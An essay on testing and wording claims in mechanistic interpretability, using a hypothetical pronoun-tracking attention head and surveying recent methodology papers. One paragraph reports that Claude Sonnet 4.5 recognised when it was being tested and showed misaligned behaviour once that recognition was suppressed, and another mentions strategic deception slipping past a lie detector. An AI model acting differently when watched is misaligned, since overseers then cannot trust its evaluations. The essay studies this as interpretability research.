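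If the numbers differ, one can run "Maria was hungry and Tom was tired. She" and patch L4.H3's output at "She" into the sentence about Anna. If the head copies gender, it writes the same thing in both sentences, so $B$ should stay the same. If the model uses identity, $B$ should fall, because Maria isn't in the sentence about Anna. This test works only if removing the head lowered $B$.

In one possible circuit, L4.H3 finds Anna, and a head in layer 5 then uses her name to find "hungry", which an earlier head has marked as describing her. Path patching from L4.H3 to the queries in layer 5 would test that link. The other parts that can use L4.H3's output at "She" are the feed-forward networks in layers 4 and 5 and the final prediction.

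To test transfer, one could use sentences in which gender gives no clue. In "Anna thanked Maria because she", readers usually take "she" to be Maria, and in "Anna scared Maria because she", they usually take it to be Anna. A model this small may not resolve such pronouns, so the model again needs to be checked before the head. If the model succeeds but L4.H3 attends to the wrong name, the claim should be limited to pronouns whose antecedent can be identified by gender.

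Requiring a claim to pass many tests also raises the chance of rejecting a true one. If each of five independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a true claim passes all five only $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of the time. A failed test should therefore count as a refutation only if its confidence interval excludes any effect large enough to matter.

### Wording a partial result

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence into three levels: associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, or what would have happened on one particular input. Attention weights and probes give associations, which support claims such as "attends to" or "is decodable from". Ablation and patching show the effects of interventions, which support claims such as "removing this head lowers accuracy". Joshi and colleagues place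 terms such as "performs" and "the circuit" on the highest level, because they suggest a complete or unique mechanism. By this scheme, a claim that L4.H3 "resolves" pronouns is two levels too strong if the evidence is attention weights.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. Language models labelled the claims, and the rate ranged from 34% to 66% across seven models given the same claims. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that the papers' findings are untrustworthy. Their own paper is inconsistent about the word "encodes", which the checklist treats as a claim of association but the labelling guide puts on the highest level. Since readers may interpret such verbs differently, it is safer to report what one measured than to rely on the verb alone.

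The following verdicts use invented results:

| Results | Justified wording | Too strong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L4.H3 gets 68% of 200 new pairs right. Nobody has intervened on it. | "In this model, L4.H3 usually attends more to the person a pronoun refers to than to the other person named. Its effect on predictions is unknown." | "L4.H3 resolves pronouns." |
| It also passes the loss and ablation steps, but patching in Maria's sentence changes nothing. | "L4.H3 helps this model predict the word after 'he' or 'she'. The evidence suggests that it passes on gender and not identity." | "L4.H3 tells the model who 'she' is." |
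| Removing L4.H3 or L3.H5 alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers $B$ sharply. The other steps succeed for the pair, and nine of ten retrained models have a similar pair. | "L4.H3 and L3.H5 together link 'he' and 'she' to the right person in this model, and either is enough. Most retrained models have a similar pair." | "L4.H3 is the model's pronoun head." |

The middle verdict would refute the original claim, even though the head passed several tests.

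Kerce and Fox's evidence doesn't yet support even the weakest of these verdicts, because they chose and scored L4.H3 on the same prompts.

### Proposals for common standards

Several groups want shared rules for such evaluations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Quirke, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes treating hypotheses as conclusions as a recurring failure and calls for stronger validation. An attention pattern like that of L4.H3 is a good source of hypotheses, but each one needs a separate test before it can be treated as a conclusion.

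In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for a system for auditing findings after publication. They begin with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study showed that both were partly right, but that their experimental methods made the results impossible to compare.

To fix this, they propose a public platform where researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of single results. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines. Software would track which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, and warn people following the claim if one of these turned out to be wrong. Such criticism already exists but is easy to miss. For example, a researcher reported in a comment on a blog post that a different test of the Mary and John circuit recovered only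 fractions of the original logit difference.

Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an imaginary study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors fix the model version and the data, inspect the altered prompts, and reproduce the main results with new random seeds. They find the first problem in the measure of success, which is the probability of the label "urgent".

Suppose a patch raises that probability from 0.10 to 0.30 but also raises the probability of "non-urgent" from 0.10 to 0.45. This would count as a success in the study, although the patch has moved the model towards the wrong label. The log ratio of the first probability to the second falls from 0 to −0.41. The score $B$ avoids this problem because it compares two candidate words.

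The proposal by Lan and colleagues is still mostly a plan. They deliberately set no specific guidelines, and their platform has no users yet. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. Their most useful idea for a claim like the one about L4.H3 is to attach criticism to particular numbers, such as the 46.9% that can't come from 29 cases. *The Story is Not the Science* proposes automating some of this work with an AI agent that examines a study's code and data alongside the paper.

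Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that explanations of a model's internals could help people evaluate it, alongside benchmark scores. To serve this purpose, claims about mechanisms must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that responds to "doctor" also responds to "male", so the training examples can't show whether the model infers gender from profession. The two possibilities lead to different predictions only for sentences unlike those in the training text.

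Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their three standards and find that no family meets all three and that attention analysis meets none. That rating seems too harsh if applied to every attention claim, because the prompt pairs above could easily refute the claim that L4.H3 attends to antecedents. It is fairer if applied to attention maps offered as explanations of what a model computes.

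*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) offers a broader checklist: precise definitions, falsifiable claims, tests of faithfulness, a concrete application, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. The last two make sense for a tool that doctors or engineers will use, but they would add little to a test of whether L4.H3 copies identity.

### Judging by usefulness

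Some researchers doubt that establishing mechanisms is worth so much effort. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a move away from complete reverse-engineering after disappointing progress. One obstacle it lists is self-repair, which prevents interventions from giving clean results. The team now judges work by proxy tasks, concrete tasks that stand in for a larger goal.

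The team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, helped persuade it. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately these networks reconstructed activations, without knowing how useful a given improvement was. Concrete tasks were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built on these features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false.

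Its main example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but had become much better at recognising that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the researchers had only a partial understanding of the model.

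If a claim is only that editing a head is useful, evidence of usefulness is enough to support it. Suppose an engineer wants fewer pronoun errors and finds that strengthening L4.H3 reduces them. The engineer should compare the edit with simpler remedies, such as rewording the prompt or training on more examples, and test for side effects on new inputs like those the system will receive. If the edit does best, the engineer can use it without knowing whether the head copies identity or gender, and tracing the circuit would add little to the decision.

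The Google DeepMind team also accepts falsifiable predictions about mechanisms as proxy tasks, such as the prediction that removing a model's "refusal" direction will make it comply with harmful requests. Most of the steps for L4.H3 would qualify, provided understanding the head serves some larger purpose.

The Sonnet example also shows why usefulness and mechanism are hard to separate. The post acknowledges that a core difficulty in such work is showing that the behaviour results from recognising a test rather than from a side effect of the intervention. The 8% is informative about alignment only if the vector removed that recognition without directly causing the bad behaviour, which is a claim about mechanism.

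Joshi and colleagues similarly object that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would produce success on the proxy but failure at the real goal. Google DeepMind acknowledges this risk with the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. It would do well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

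A claim about mechanism therefore needs the fuller tests when people will rely on it for untested inputs or to explain a decision. Kerce and Fox suggest uses of this kind in medicine, law and finance. Developers would diagnose errors by inspecting L4.H3, and regulators could receive the record "semantic head L4.H3 validated appropriateness". If the head only copies gender, that record could give a false reason for a correct decision, and the system's accuracy wouldn't reveal the mistake.

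### What to do first on a small budget

For this model, the evaluation is limited mainly by the researcher's time. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one run of two passes over 2 million stories of about 200 tokens each needs around $9 \times 10^{16}$ operations. A modern data-centre GPU could do that in under an hour even at a tenth of its peak speed, so retraining the model ten times is practical. Writing varied prompts and tracing connections would take much longer.

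An evaluator with only a day or two should first measure $B$ in the intact model and compare the 64 numbers that L4.H3 can copy for different names, since either check could end the investigation within an hour. The next steps are to score all 36 heads on the new prompt pairs, then remove the best heads, singly and together, and compare the results with those from removing random heads in the same layers. These steps take little time and test the rival explanations most likely to be true.

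Splitting the loss takes little extra work once the ablation code exists. Tracing is worth the effort only if removing the heads lowers $B$, because otherwise there is no effect to trace. Retraining can wait until someone wants to make a claim about the design rather than this one model. Human ratings should come last, since a single comparison can take hundreds of judgements.

The order of the steps changes for a large commercial model. Outsiders can't retrain it, so the claim has to name that model and version. Testing every pair of heads is also impractical, since even Llama-3.1-8B has more than 500,000 pairs. A researcher would do better to search with random masks, as Bair and colleagues did, and save the detailed tests for the few heads whose effects hold up on new prompts.
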